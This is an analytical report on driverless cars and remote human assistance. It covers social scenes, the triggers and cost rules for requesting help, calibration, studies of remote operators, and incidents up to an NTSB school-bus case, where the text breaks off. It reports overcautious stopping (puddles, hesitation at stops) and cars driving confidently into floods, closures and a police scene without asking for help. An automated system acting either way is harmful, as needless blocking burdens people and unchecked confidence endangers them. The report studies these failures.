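Besides hesitating too much, driverless cars sometimes fail to stop when they should. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a test by Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post, who recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk on his street in San Francisco. He would step on to the stripes, look at the car and wait to see whether it stopped. The software may have treated his waiting as a sign that he was letting the car go first. But pedestrians have legal priority at a marked crosswalk, so a careful driver would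 have stopped. Fowler tested only one crossing, and his count cannot show whether the cars did worse than human drivers there.

The Wall Street Journal reported that by late 2025, Waymo's cars had lost their reputation as the most polite drivers in San Francisco. More assertive driving should shorten the wait at a four-way stop, but it may also make a car more likely to drive on when a pedestrian hesitates. A company can make its software less cautious to reduce unnecessary waiting, or more cautious to reduce failures to yield. To reduce both, it has to make the software better at telling who is giving way.

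Driverless cars can also block each other. In December 2025, a video of three Waymo cars stuck on a San Francisco street spread on social media. *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) reported that one car, facing uphill, had lightly hit another that was apparently pulling out of a driveway. The two stopped and blocked the third. InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars, described a follow-up video in which somebody who appeared to be a Waymo technician got into one car and moved it, making room for another to drive off. Many viewers saw a failure to negotiate, which may explain why the cars touched but not necessarily why they stayed put. Two human drivers would normally stop after a collision too, though they would probably move aside once they saw they were blocking the street.

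### When the scene changes the rules

Sometimes a driver has to recognise an event before the objects in it make sense. In many American states, cars in a funeral procession may follow the leader through a light that has turned red. A driver who sees only a line of ordinary cars will think they are running the light, and may pull out into the middle of the procession. A strip of tape across a street may mark a crime scene, a marathon or a freshly painted line, and each calls for a different detour. A power cut that turns off the traffic lights can change the rules for a whole district.

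Emergency scenes are the best-documented example. One of Waymo's illustrations of its remote assistance tool shows a car finding its way past an active emergency vehicle. Wempe wrote that if a Motional car encounters an emergency scene, a remote assistant may direct it to a particular place, or have it stop safely, while people assess the situation. Waymo leaves its more complex emergency work to its event response team in the United States, which also deals with the police and arranges towing.

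How a driverless car should respond to a fire engine depends on what the crew is doing, and the car can get the response wrong. In one complaint from the 2023 study of public resistance, a self-driving car had been near a fire engine at a traffic light. When the light turned green, the car drove around the engine and parked in a bus stop, although the road ahead was clear. It is unclear from the complaint whether the engine had its lights and siren on. If so, the car may have pulled over to obey the law, though in a bad place. Otherwise, the engine was just another vehicle in traffic, and the car had no reason to stop.

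The Conversation argues that the world will always produce new surprises of this kind. Developers call them edge cases, meaning rare situations that they did not anticipate, and tend to assume that their number is finite. People use judgement when they meet an entirely new situation. Software that lacks this judgement can guess or stop. Stopping was the most common response to anything unusual in the researchers' videos, and it is dangerous in front of a fire station or a moving fire engine.

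That argument is strong against software that needs a rule for each situation in advance, but weaker against software that can generalise from situations it has already encountered. Most human drivers can handle a funeral procession without having seen every possible one. The researchers' videos show that the cars of the time often failed to generalise, but they do not show that later cars must also fail.

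### When people block, test or harass the car

A person standing in front of a driverless car may be a child playing a game, somebody who needs help, a prankster, a protester or a thief. The car has to stop for all of them, so that decision is easy. It is harder to decide whether to then wait, back away, speak to the person through a loudspeaker or call the police. A human driver can glare, sound the horn or plead, and the person in the road knows the driver may lose patience. People who block a driverless car know it is very unlikely to push through.

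In extreme cases, social understanding is more useful before a car reaches a crowd than after. *Waymo Money, Waymo Problems* (New York Review of Architecture, 2025) describes how people covered Waymo cars in graffiti and set them on fire during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025. A remote assistant can give a car little useful advice once a crowd has surrounded it, but a dispatcher could have recognised earlier what was happening downtown and kept the cars away.

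Researchers also study milder hostility toward driverless cars. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of work on how such cars communicate with people outside them, cites separate studies of honking at driverless vehicles and of "griefing", a video game term for annoying others on purpose. The two call for different responses. A driver who honks usually wants the car to move, so the horn is useful information if the software can interpret it. A griefer wants to see how the car reacts, and every reaction may encourage another attempt.

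Far more people probably help these machines than harass them. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots*, studied delivery robots on city streets and found that the robots got through because people in effect granted them passage. They call this effort "accommodation work". *Breaking ground* (2025), a video study of AI systems in trial use, applies the idea to how people fit new technology into everyday walking and driving. If the same thing happens around driverless taxis, some trips go smoothly because a pedestrian stepped back or another driver reversed. Those trips then look like successes for the software, because the car's record doesn't show the help from strangers.

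### What companies claim and what outsiders have seen

Waymo's statement about crossing guards is unusually specific. In the same 2024 post, Waymo also says its cars can avoid a swerving vehicle, which mainly requires fast reactions. Other companies make broader claims. Steakley told Markey that Tesla designed its ADS to drive safely in common and uncommon scenarios without remote assistance. Motional says its cars can handle 99 per cent of routine driving situations, and includes a vehicle parked illegally across the lanes in the remaining one per cent. Nobody outside Motional can test that figure without knowing what the company counts as a situation.

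The independent evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more informative about negotiation than about people directing traffic. Brown's account of hesitation at four-way intersections contrasts with the reports of assertive Waymo cars. They may describe different companies, or the same software at different times, and neither includes a rate per mile. Videos can show that a problem exists and how it unfolds, but they are a poor guide to how often problems occur, because people are more likely to upload strange encounters than dull ones. They also rarely show whether a remote assistant influenced what the car did.

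Company records could fill some of that gap, but none of the seven companies divided its requests into social and physical ones for Markey, and no company appears to publish such a breakdown. McNamara wrote that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day so that it has enough staff, and argued that the raw number is not material to understanding how the ADS performs. He has a point about the raw number, but a thousand cabin checks reveal nothing about how the software interprets people, which is a good reason to publish the numbers by type. Waymo must already sort its requests somehow, because it certifies its assistants for each type.

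Even a full breakdown would leave out scenes that a car misread without sending a request. The car that stopped for the family and then drove at them may not have sent one.

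## Does the car know when to ask for help?

A remote assistant who answers requests can help only if the car sends one. SAE International's definition of remote assistance covers situations that the ADS cannot manage, but does not specify how the ADS detects them. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that such a situation could lead to unreasonable risk, so failing to detect it can be dangerous. If the software misinterprets a scene with high confidence, the car drives on without asking the remote assistant for help.

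*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes help that a car requests from help that a remote worker offers unprompted. Unprompted help requires somebody to watch the cars, but most companies have their remote assistants wait for a request, so the car's software usually has to detect the problem.

### What can set off a request

Engineers can choose from several kinds of trigger, and each has a blind spot.

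| Trigger | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | The scene meets a condition that engineers specified, such as a path that crosses a lane divider | Scenes that nobody thought of |
| Low confidence | The software gives even its best interpretation a low probability | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between modules | Two parts of the software interpret the scene differently | Mistakes that both parts share |
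| Unfamiliar input | The sensor data look unlike the data that engineers used for training | Ordinary-looking scenes with an unusual meaning |
| No progress | The car has not moved for a set time | Cars that keep moving |

*AURA* (2026), a study of urban navigation in which software and a person share control, includes a hand-written rule for flagging camera images that need a human takeover. The software draws its planned path on the front camera image, marks impassable areas such as walls, and flags the image if those areas cover more than 10 per cent of the path. The rule would work for a fallen tree but could miss a police officer's raised palm, which covers very little of the path.

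AURA also uses a large vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to compare the planned path with the correct one and judge whether the plan follows the person's instructions. This resembles a check for disagreement between modules, but it needs the correct path in advance, so it suits recorded trips better than live ones.

A more general problem with hand-written rules is that no company can write one for every scenario, as The Next Web pointed out in 2026 after Waymo cars drove into floodwater. A timer avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on why the car has stopped, but it only catches failures that bring the car to a halt. In four sets of tests on robots that handle objects, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) found that getting stuck or making no progress accounted for only 12 to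 30 per cent of failures. The proportion for cars may be quite different, but a timer wouldn't catch a car that drives past a road closure until the roadworks force it to stop.

### When a request is worth its cost

Asking for help takes up a person's time and may delay passengers and other traffic. A simple rule compares that cost with the benefit. Let p be the chance that the car makes an error alone, q the chance that it makes one with the person's answer, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of asking. The expected loss is p × L if the car acts alone and q × L + c if it asks. It should therefore ask when:

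(p − q) × L > c

In an invented example, p = 0.02, q = 0.005, L = 1,000 and c = 5. Asking reduces the expected loss from errors by 0.015 × 1,000 = 15. This is more than the cost of 5, so the car should ask. With these values of q, L and c, the car should ask whenever p is above 0.01.

Now suppose that p is still 0.02, but the software wrongly estimates it at 0.001. The calculated benefit becomes (0.001 − 0.005) × 1,000 = −4, which means that the person appears more likely to make an error than the car. The software would not request help even if the cost of asking were zero. In 1,000 such scenes, the car would make about 20 errors instead of about 5. A better remote assistant would not solve this, because even with a perfect one (q = 0), the calculated benefit would be only 1, which is below the cost of asking.

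The software can also overestimate p and ask for help when it should act alone. If the true p is 0.001 but the software estimates 0.02, it sends a request with an expected cost of 10, when acting alone would have had an expected cost of 1. Its estimate of L can be wrong too. Software that mistakes an armed arrest for ordinary traffic will probably underestimate both the chance of an error and the harm that error could do.

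### Teaching software to defer

Confidence scores are useful here only if they match how often the software is right. If it gives itself a 2 per cent chance of error in each of many scenes, it should get about 2 per cent of them wrong. Researchers call this property calibration, and *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) examines it in teams of people and machines. That paper also cites work from 2020 on "learning to defer", which trains software to choose between answering and passing the case to a person. The software learns from examples of its own mistakes and the person's, so in effect it learns when p is larger than q.

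Choosing between the machine's answer and the human's can still waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task that has four possible answers. The correct answer depends on two facts. The machine has access to only one of them, and the human expert only to the other. Neither can solve the task alone, and even an ideal system for choosing between their answers gets some cases wrong. A system that combines both facts gets every case right. Remote assistance already combines what the person and the ADS each know, but the software still has to request the missing information.

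Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a set of plausible answers instead of a single best guess. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies it to robots that use a language model to plan their actions. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out, and if it contains several, the robot asks a person to choose.

An invented driving example shows how the method works:

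1. Engineers collect 99 scenes for which they know the correct answer.
2. For each scene, they subtract the probability that the software gave the correct answer from 1. A high score means that the software found the truth surprising.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, which in this example is 0.80.
4. In a new scene, the software keeps every answer to which it gives a probability of at least 0.20.

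If the software gives an officer's gesture a 0.55 probability of meaning "go", 0.40 "stop" and 0.05 "turn", both "go" and "stop" remain possible answers and the car sends a request for help. If "go" gets 0.93, only that answer remains and the car acts on it. The mathematics guarantees that the remaining answers will include the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time on average.

The guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same mix as the 99 the engineers collected. This is a serious limitation for remote assistance, which is largely meant for scenes that nobody collected. A car that has never encountered a funeral procession may give "these drivers are running the light" a probability of 0.93 and not ask for help.

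### How well software predicts trouble

Much of the recent evidence comes from cars in which a human driver takes over from the automation when something seems wrong. Researchers then test whether software could have predicted the takeover. This is an imperfect substitute for studying remote assistance, because drivers also take over in situations the software would have handled.

*BATON* (2026), a benchmark of everyday driving with driver-assistance software, limited each model to one false alarm per hour of driving. The best model caught 28 per cent of takeovers, with a median earliest warning of 3 seconds, the longest the test allowed. *BATON* also examined openpilot, a driver-assistance system that estimates the probability of its own disengagement, and concluded that most of the problem remained unsolved there too, though the test set for that comparison had only five routes.

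In November 2026, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* reported results for a model at two levels of sensitivity. At the lower setting, the model detected 102 of 308 disengagements (33.1 per cent), but only 61 of them at least a second in advance, and it gave false alarms in 2.3 per cent of the periods when no takeover followed. At the higher setting, it detected 57.1 per cent, but false alarms rose to 10 per cent. These false alarm rates are per short window of driving, so they are not directly comparable with the hourly limit in BATON.

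Explaining a disengagement afterwards seems easier. *DRARL* (2025) looks for states that would be very unlikely given the software's training data, and uses them to find which object caused a disengagement and when. In one case, it traced the cause to the moment a pedestrian began to speed up. The method correctly identified 92.5 per cent of 2,400 frames from "casual" disengagements, apparently those with no cause in the scene. This rose to 99.7 per cent when the researchers assumed that only objects within 20 metres could be responsible. But the method starts from a known disengagement, and a car deciding whether to request help doesn't have that information.

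### Incidents without a timely request

In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman (2025) argues that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car "did not detect that it was time to ask" for human help. He attributes this to machine learning's tendency to be overconfident in situations outside its training data. The public record fits his argument fairly well, though it rarely shows whether a car sent a request.

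One of his examples is freshly poured concrete, which he says has caused trouble for two robotaxi companies. In August 2023, a Cruise car drove into a construction area on Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco and stopped in wet concrete. According to Autoblog (2023), workers had closed off the street with cones, and people with flags stood at either end. Cruise offered no explanation. If the car had asked for help before it reached the cones, it would probably have avoided the concrete, because a remote assistant could have seen that the street was closed without recognising the concrete as wet.

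The police scene is less clear. Early one morning in November 2025, a Waymo car with a passenger drove through a Los Angeles intersection during an arrest. Police1's *Bystander video shows Waymo obliviously driving through LAPD standoff* describes the car turning left past several police cruisers with lights and sirens on, and a suspect held at gunpoint. But El-Bawab, Stone and Looft (2025) reported in *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* that police said they had not yet closed the intersection. Waymo said its car had come to a street blocked by police vehicles, then turned into an area where other cars were also driving.

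The car may therefore have followed an ordinary rule of taking the open street when another is blocked. Most human drivers would have noticed the guns and wanted to avoid the area. Waymo said the car was near the scene for no more than 15 seconds, which left a remote assistant little time to receive a request, understand the scene and answer. The best time to ask was when the car reached the first blocked street, before it turned.

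Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to handle road closures. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, recorded that the recall concerned software that could let a car enter and drive in freeway construction zones (*Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). The problem came back that autumn. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car news site AutoSpies, cites a filing that lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none had caused a collision or injury, and stopped highway trips until its cars could handle such closures.

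AutoSpies also describes a crash on 8 May 2026 that seems to be the clearest example of misplaced confidence. Officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, the intersection appeared clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The ADS had apparently interpreted the gesture correctly but did not keep obeying it once the officer was out of view. A low-confidence trigger might not have helped, because an intersection that looks empty is usually safe to enter. A hand-written rule could have made the car request help or wait until the officer reappeared.

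In other cases, the software detected a problem but didn't respond properly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It slowed but drove in, and the water swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the fault as slowing without stopping after detecting a flooded lane that the car may not be able to cross. Koopman's phrase doesn't quite fit this case, since the ADS had at least some evidence of danger.

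Alerting a remote operator is not enough if the car doesn't wait for a reply. In Cruise's worst incident, in October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. Koopman points out in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car had alerted Cruise's remote operations centre but moved before getting a reply. It had misdiagnosed the crash, so it treated pulling over as the safe response.

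### Asking even when confident

Waymo's cars may ask for help even when the ADS could confidently proceed, which partly answers Koopman. McNamara called this "a helpful safety redundancy". It makes a single confidence score less important. For example, if another part of the software detects an officer in the road, it could trigger a request even when the planner has a clear path.

This is a sensible precaution, but the ADS still has to recognise that the situation is ambiguous. The ADS also keeps driving after it sends a request, so the advice may come too late. In a scene like the one in Los Angeles, the car would need to stop or slow down until it got an answer.

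Stopping too readily also causes trouble. In *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle*, Wilkins describes a Waymo car that held up traffic in Austin because of a small puddle. Other vehicles drove through it easily, according to The Independent's *Waymo robotaxi in puddle gaffe just months before its London launch* (2026). The same report mentions two other Waymo cars in Austin that drove into a larger puddle and stopped there. The software has to judge how deep the water is, because making every car more cautious about water would not fix both problems.

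The decision rule gives a rough idea of how many false alarms are worth accepting. Suppose that a car checks itself in 1,000 short stretches of driving and is about to make an error in 10 of them. These numbers are invented, but the detection and false-alarm rates can come from the November 2026 study of driver takeovers:

| Setting | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | About 3 | About 23 |
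| Sensitive | About 6 | About 99 |

With the earlier invented costs, each false alarm costs 10, made up of 5 for asking and 5 for the risk that the person answers wrongly. Each error caught saves about 990. The sensitive setting adds about 760 in false alarms but saves nearly 2,400 more in errors, so it is well worth using. If the likely error is only a scraped bumper, with L = 100, the extra false alarms cost about 420 and the extra savings are only about 230. A car should therefore ask more readily when a mistake could injure somebody. This assumes that the warning comes early enough to use. At its strict setting, the study found a median warning of one second, which is only enough time for the car to start braking.

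Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce requests, because they pay people to answer them. Koopman warns that tracking how often cars ask for help harms safety if managers press for a lower number. McNamara reported that improvements to Waymo's software had materially reduced requests per mile. That may well be true, but the rate would also fall if the software became more confident without becoming more accurate. For outsiders to tell the difference, Waymo would need to publish how often its cars made mistakes without requesting help.

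When a car doesn't ask for help, people at the scene sometimes have to request it for the car. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a review of driverless car incidents, found that in many of them first responders had to get remote assistance or disable the self-driving system by hand. The Los Angeles police have a 24-hour hotline for coordinating with Waymo. Officers can use it to report a car that has not requested help, though by then the car may already have driven into the scene of an arrest.

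## How well can a person judge a street scene from a screen?

A remote assistant sees the street through the car's cameras and often starts watching after a confusing situation has begun. Researchers have measured how quickly people handle requests from a screen, how hard they find the work and how much they like the tools. Few studies have measured whether people interpret the scene correctly, so most of the evidence on social understanding is indirect.

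### What a remote assistant misses

A remote assistant usually enters a session without context and may not know what led up to it, as Tener and Lanir (2025) point out in *Guiding, not Driving*, a study of an interface for remote assistance. One of their participants described it as landing in the interface "from nowhere". Suppose an officer is directing traffic after a crash. A driver approaching the junction has watched him for half a block, seen which street he let through last, and noticed the cars ahead obeying him. A remote assistant who opens the request may see only a man with one arm raised. The assistant may also have been busy with something else. An expert quoted in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) thought remote driving would pay only if staff used their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet.

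Waymo's rewind function lets the person see some of what happened before they connected, though watching it takes time. Cameras also partly replace peripheral vision, but the person has to know which view to open. Six of the 14 people in Tener and Lanir's test wanted an all-round view for some manoeuvres, particularly from the rear camera, and five wanted cameras they could control. Sound is harder to replace. Zoox passes on sounds that its automated driving system detects, which probably works better for a siren than for something an officer shouts across the street.

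A remote assistant may be able to see where a pedestrian is looking but can't make eye contact, because the pedestrian sees an empty driver's seat. The assistant also can't nod, wave back or shrug. Good cameras can show more of the street than a driver sees, so the assistant's main disadvantages are probably the lack of context and of any way to reply.

### Situation awareness

Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is going on around you well enough to act. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, of automated vehicles, use a model that Mica Endsley published in 1995. It has three levels, and each depends on the one below. For the officer at the crash, they would be:

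1. **Perception.** The remote assistant sees a man in dark clothes with his arm raised, and two vans behind him.
2. **Comprehension.** The assistant works out that he is a police officer and is holding back the cross street.
3. **Prediction.** The assistant expects him to hold that traffic for a few more seconds, so the car can go.

Distance can cause errors in perception, the first level, that then spread to the others. The car's sensors record the scene, a network transmits it and a screen displays it, and each step can distort it. Schrank and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people watching a remote place by video did badly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. Video has improved since then, but a sharper picture helps mostly with perception and doesn't show the assistant what the officer was doing a minute ago.

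Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argued in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that situation awareness differs significantly between ordinary driving and operating a car remotely, and that the industry's definitions should reflect this. They were mainly concerned with remote driving. A remote assistant has less need to feel the car's speed or the slope of the road, but the same need to understand what people in the road are doing.

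### Speed and workload in the German test

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a complete workplace for remote assistance and tested it in a simulator. Forty-one people took part, and Schrank and colleagues analysed the 34 with complete data. They were 23 to 31 years old, and all had the technical qualifications that German law requires for the job. Each sat in front of six monitors and a touchscreen and dealt with three scenes:

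- The car stops at a puddle that reflects the surrounding buildings, and the participant clears it to drive on.
- A parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the participant sets waypoints around it through the oncoming lane.
- A road is closed, and the participant chooses an alternative route.

The participants handled each scene on its own, then twice more while doing a memory task that stood in for other work. They heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous digit (the "1-back" version) or the one before that ("2-back"). These are the averages across the three scenes:

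| Memory task | Time to accept the request | Time to resolve it | Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | Self-rated workload (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 s | 43.5 s | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| 1-back | 6.2 s | 40.6 s | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 2-back | 6.1 s | 47.4 s | 6.0 | 10.3 |

The memory task clearly made the work feel harder, but its effect on speed is less certain. Participants took about seven seconds longer with the 2-back task than with the 1-back task, but neither time differed significantly from the time with no memory task. Everyone did the scenes without the memory task first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowing.

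Even the puddle, which needed only a clearance, took more than half a minute to resolve. Working remote assistants should be faster, because the participants were beginners who had explored the workplace for five to ten minutes before a guided run through the scenes. These results are compatible with Waymo's claim that its staff typically answer within seconds.

The awareness score needs more caution. Schrank and colleagues calculated it from three sets of ratings:

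situation awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

A second task raises the demand on attention, so a person's self-rating score can fall even if they understand the street just as well. It is more worrying that somebody who confidently mistakes a police officer for a passer-by can report excellent understanding. Like a car's confidence score, a self-rating does not detect confident mistakes.

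Schrank and colleagues did not score whether participants judged the scenes correctly, and participants had little to judge. The screen suggested an action, such as giving clearance, the experimenter had already taken everyone through all three scenes, and the puddle was always safe to cross. A test of judgement would need to include some scenes with deep water and count how often participants sent the car into it.

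### Commands, paths and the wording of questions

One of the three scenes in Tener and Lanir's test seems closer to needing social understanding, because police are blocking the road. Twelve of the 14 participants had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, many of them in the army, and the other two developed such systems. The participants clicked through a 175-screen prototype during a video call and guided the car with commands such as "Reroute" or "Bypass from Left".

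The prototype marked the police vehicles with a red circle and offered commands suited to the situation. Tener and Lanir assumed that a stuck car would usually detect why it had stopped, and they made sure participants understood the scene before giving them the tasks. This was reasonable for a test of buttons and menus, but it meant participants never had to work out for themselves what the police wanted.

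The study therefore measured usability and acceptance. The prototype scored 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7, about the same as the benchmark from earlier studies of other products. Its information quality scored 3.5, somewhat worse than the benchmark of 3.0. All but one of the participants thought guiding a car by commands was realistic and desirable, though four of them said it depended on the situation. For a busy junction, four participants preferred a steering wheel and pedals, and one explained that she might have to react to a motorcycle. This agrees with the Munich specialists' view that advice is poorly suited to negotiation. However, because the images were static and participants could not estimate the speed of other vehicles, the test can't show how well anyone would have judged a gap in traffic.

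One comment from the interviews may matter more than the scores. A participant who had founded a company that engineers autonomous vehicles said that his business unit had once built a view combining data from several sensors, and users "stopped using the cameras". A simplified drawing of the scene may be all a remote assistant needs to deal with a fallen tree, but it may show a person in the road as a generic pedestrian, without the uniform, facial expression or gesture. The assistant would then be studying the ADS's interpretation of the scene, which is in doubt. Three other participants, however, cautioned that live video absorbs so much attention that people may miss a warning at the edge of the screen.

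Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) measured a form of accuracy in *Introducing ROADS*. They asked 23 people with no experience of remote control to guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks. Participants chose one of the software's suggested paths, placed waypoints, or drew a path with the mouse. One to four cars needed help at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with all of them.

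| Method | Workload (out of 20) | Usability (out of 100) | Deviation from the lane centre (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested path | 6.1 | 82 | 96 |
| Placing waypoints | 8.0 | 65 | 132 |
| Drawing a path | 9.7 | 58 | 130 |

Choosing a path was easiest, and it also kept the cars closest to the middle of the lane, as expected when software draws the path. People who drew paths missed the most requests, especially when four cars were waiting. But no road worker was directing the traffic, and the researchers left out latency. Distance from the middle of the lane shows how neatly a person guided a car through the roadworks, but a perfectly centred path would still be wrong if a road worker were holding up a stop sign.

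None of these experiments varied the wording of a request, although the wording could affect the answer. "Is the officer waving the car through?" is quick to answer, but it directs attention to one person and may encourage a yes. An open question such as "What is happening here?" takes longer to answer, but it may lead the remote assistant to notice a second officer whom the ADS missed. A suggested action, like those on the DLR screen, could also encourage the assistant to agree.

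*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to studying what people understand from a video. Ten people watched eight driving videos from motorways, rural roads, residential streets and main roads. When each video stopped, they described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The researchers asked open questions to learn what people notice when rigid ones do not limit them, and collected the answers to build a classification. Researchers could extend this method fairly cheaply by asking different groups different questions and comparing their predictions with what happened after the video stopped.

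### Answering a gesture

A driver who doesn't understand an officer can open the window and ask. A remote assistant needs equipment on the outside of the car to do the same. Tener, Lanir and Boker, in *You, Me, and the AV*, a 2025 workshop paper, consider how displays, lights, speakers and projectors might connect the office with the street. They describe three roles for the car:

- **Enabler.** The car works like a telephone. A pedestrian might talk to the remote operator by video on the windscreen.
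- **Augmenter.** The operator speaks directly and the car adds something. For example, the operator says that the car will pass on the left, and the car projects its route on to the road.
- **Mediator.** The two people have no direct contact. The operator types a message, and the car displays it.

With such equipment, an operator could tell road workers that he has noticed them, or acknowledge an officer directing traffic at a broken light. A resident blocked in by the driverless car could press a button on it and ask someone to move it.

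The paper proposes these ideas but contains no experiment. Tener and colleagues report that external displays have improved pedestrians' decisions and sense of safety in earlier studies, but usually in simple scenes where a car slowly approaches somebody who wants to cross. They leave open whether people would trust a voice more than a written message, and how much the conversation would add to the operator's workload. After the DLR test, Schrank and colleagues favoured giving passenger communication to separate staff. That would work less well for a conversation with a police officer, because the remote assistant would need it to find out what to tell the car.

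Remote assistants also face a problem that human drivers don't, because they may communicate with people on the street without controlling the car. In the paper's police example, the operator lets the officer know that a human controls the car, which would be true of remote driving but not of remote assistance. If the assistant tells a pedestrian to cross and the ADS then moves off, the message has made the street more dangerous. Any message about what the car will do should therefore come from the ADS's own plan, unless the assistant can reliably hold the car still. It is safer for the assistant to ask questions or say what he or she has seen.

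People on the street also need a way to contact the remote assistant. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants companies to agree on one procedure for immobilising a car, opening its doors and contacting a remote assistant (Los Angeles Times, *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, 2026). He said a firefighter on a four-minute response will not look up which company's car is in the way.

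### Asleep or ill?

Remote staff also have to judge people inside the car. When a trip ends and the passenger doesn't get out or answer, staff must decide whether that person is asleep, drunk or ill. This is closer to customer support than to remote assistance, but staff have the same trouble judging someone through a camera.

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo car on his way home from a party in Los Angeles. A remote assistant spoke to him repeatedly through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

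Staff usually try the speakers and interior cameras first. If the passenger does not respond, company rules often require them to call 911. Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Roger Patterson, a commander in the local emergency medical service. About 3 per cent of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco officials gave the reporters no figure.

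This doesn't show that remote staff have poor judgement. A taxi driver can shake a silent passenger by the shoulder and will usually know within seconds whether the passenger is ill, while a remote assistant may be unable to tell whether the passenger is breathing. When a caller can't tell, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. If 3 per cent of silent passengers need an ambulance, calling one is worthwhile whenever failing to help an ill person would be more than about 33 times as bad as a wasted trip. It easily would be if the person's heart may have stopped, but not every hospital visit is that serious.

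The city bears most of the burden of cautious calls. Patterson told Austin's council in April 2026 that the calls use a lot of resources, and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argued that companies have less incentive to solve a problem when somebody else takes responsibility for it. A breathing sensor, or a company employee who could reach the car quickly, would probably prevent more needless calls than better training in reading video.

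We can't tell from the 99 calls how accurate the staff are overall, because the calls leave out passengers who woke up when spoken to and any ill passengers whom staff took to be asleep. The judgement is much easier when the passenger replies. In December 2025, a woman on her way to hospital gave birth in the back seat of a Waymo car in San Francisco. The car detected unusual activity, and the remote assistant who called to check on her contacted 911.

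### From one session to a full shift

Simulators are good for comparing tools because everyone can face the same scene and a wrong answer hurts nobody. They are less informative about people who do the job every day. Some of Colley and colleagues' participants asked for a way to reverse a car, but the tool already had one, as trained staff would presumably know. Remote drivers in Las Vegas braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience, according to field data analysed in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025). Remote assistants may improve similarly.

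Experience could also make remote assistants worse at noticing exceptions. An assistant who has approved driving through hundreds of harmless puddles may spend less time looking at the next one. An experimental session of an hour or two can't reproduce that habit or the tiredness at the end of a night shift.

The experiments are also too small to measure rare mistakes. The DLR participants and Colley and colleagues' participants together faced about 1,000 requests. Even if every request had tested judgement and nobody had made a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by a common statistical rule. If one in ten of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips led to a request, which is an invented share, that error rate would mean about 120 wrong answers a week. The true rate could be higher still, because this calculation treats the answers as independent when only 57 people gave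 them.

Studying people at work would help, but the usual test of situation awareness interrupts them with questions. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) reviewed the methods for remote drivers and concluded that such interruptions suit a closed track but not public roads, where eye tracking and ratings by an observer are more practical. In remote assistance, a company can also save the video from a request and show it later to somebody who hasn't seen it. It can pause the recording when an officer raises his arm, ask the viewer what the officer wants, and compare the answer with what the officer did next.

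## What happens when the person's answer is wrong?

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about it. The assistant answered incorrectly, and the car drove past while the bus was picking up children. The exchange became public seven weeks later, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, published a preliminary account.

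### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a clear, dry morning on a 35 mph street with two through lanes in each direction and no divider. Events happened in this order:

1. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were out.
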